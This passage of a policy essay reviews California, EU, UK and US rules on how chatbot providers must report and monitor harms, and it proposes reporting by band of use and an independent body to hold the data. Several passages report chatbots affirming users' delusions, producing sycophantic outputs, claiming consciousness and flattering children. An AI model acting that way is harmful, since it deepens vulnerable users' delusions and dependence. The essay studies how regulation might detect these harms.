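A second California law goes further, but only for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, in September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Several measures in the text published by CalMatters (2026) bear on heavy use and delusions. From 1 July 2027, default settings must turn off memory across conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, and limit minors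 to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively or claiming a special understanding of the child.

Under the statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is looser than Lecher's report that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A growing delusion without such a threat triggers neither response.

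The law does create some useful records. Operators must offer a way for third parties to report incidents, and the state's Attorney General must open a complaints channel by 2028. After a parental notification, or once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. To enforce a two-hour daily limit, operators will also have to measure each child's use, which is needed to place a case in a band.

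Two details weaken the law as protection against tail harms. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", but a tail harm may fall mostly on unusually vulnerable children. It also deletes the three-hour break reminder for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, six months before the new time limits begin.

### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident includes an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Article 73 requires providers to report such incidents within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Article 72 requires them to monitor each system throughout its lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text after the July 2026 amendment.

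Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into certain regulated products. Ordinary conversational chatbots are not normally high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The draft guidance and reporting template in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) still give the old start date of August 2026.

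Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a separate provision, matters more for chatbots today. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

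Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way of complying, a provider should report serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the model, and the chain of events. The provider should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the model's outputs and any related patterns from monitoring. Providers should also look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media posts, and make it easy for users to report them.

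A hospital admission for psychosis would plausibly qualify if it followed weeks of a chatbot affirming a delusion. But the deadline runs from when the provider learns of the admission, and it never learns of most such admissions.

OpenAI also has duties under the Digital Services Act, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The company must now assess systemic risks, which under the Act include serious harm to mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. The deadline for compliance is the end of November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

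The Act also lets approved researchers request data for studying such risks. They could ask for results by band of use, but it is uncertain what they will get. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of ChatGPT's users there. The data may therefore miss heavy users who never run a search, such as a man who spends the night discussing his secret mission.

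### Medical devices, and questions from US officials

Rules for medical devices come closest to pharmacovigilance. In Great Britain, new requirements for monitoring devices already on sale took effect on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to tell the MHRA about serious incidents and the actions they take in response. In the US, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

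General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules in both countries because the duty to report depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. If a therapy app and a general chatbot gave the same dangerous reply, only the app's maker might have to report it. SB 1119 may reinforce this division because it requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from diagnosing or treating minors unless the chatbot is a regulated device for that purpose.

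In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study and require the companies to report to the agency, not to the public.

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, published timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and direct notice to users exposed to them. These measures are closer to what monitoring of delusion reinforcement needs than any of the statutes above. They are only requests, but the attorneys general can sue.

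None of these reporting rules requires a company to give results by level of use, so a company could comply with all of them without disclosing whether its heaviest 1% of users fall ill more often than the rest. The European code offers the most opportunity to report this, since a provider could describe heavy users as the affected group or include the pattern in its final report. Regulators could close the gap by adding a short section to existing forms that asks for the number of users and the number of cases at each level of use, and the hours of use at which each level begins.

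### Who should hold the data

The provider controls the logs, and it has to pay if they are used to prove that its product hurt someone. SB 243 lets injured users claim at least $1,000 for each violation, and SB 1119 allows penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child. This discourages careful screening, which produces evidence for people suing the company, since a company that never looks can truthfully report that it knows of few cases. Duties that begin when a provider "becomes aware" add to the incentive not to look.

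Leaving the data with the provider does have advantages. Its staff understand the product, can act within hours, and need not copy intimate conversations to another organisation that might leak them. The daily checks in the design above should therefore stay inside the company, while another organisation can do the slower work of counting cases and calculating risks.

An independent body, such as a public health institute, could match usage records with diagnoses. The provider would send it each consenting user's usage band and model versions, and clinics would send diagnoses and dates of first symptoms. The body would publish totals for each band on a fixed schedule and delete the identities when it no longer needed them. The provider would never see who fell ill, the clinics would never see the usage records of people they do not treat, and neither could delay an unwelcome result. A levy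 on providers could pay for the work, provided that they had no say in who did it.

Independent audits are a partial substitute. Under SB 1119, large operators must have one by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings, but the operator chooses the auditor and may restrict copying and note-taking. The public gets a high-level summary, and the Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data, but the enacted text omits that provision.

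Outside researchers also need providers to keep the data until they ask for it. The amended AI Act allows the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and retain records, but only to check compliance with the Act. This purpose excludes most research on how heavy use relates to illness. Providers could instead keep records of weekly hours of use and model versions, but not the text of conversations, for a fixed period and let the independent body copy them regularly.

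To weaken the incentive not to look for harms, legislators could follow Gailmard and colleagues' advice and protect companies that report promptly and honestly. The protection should cover reporting, for example by barring penalties for having found the cases, but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a company could keep selling a dangerous model as long as it reported the harm.
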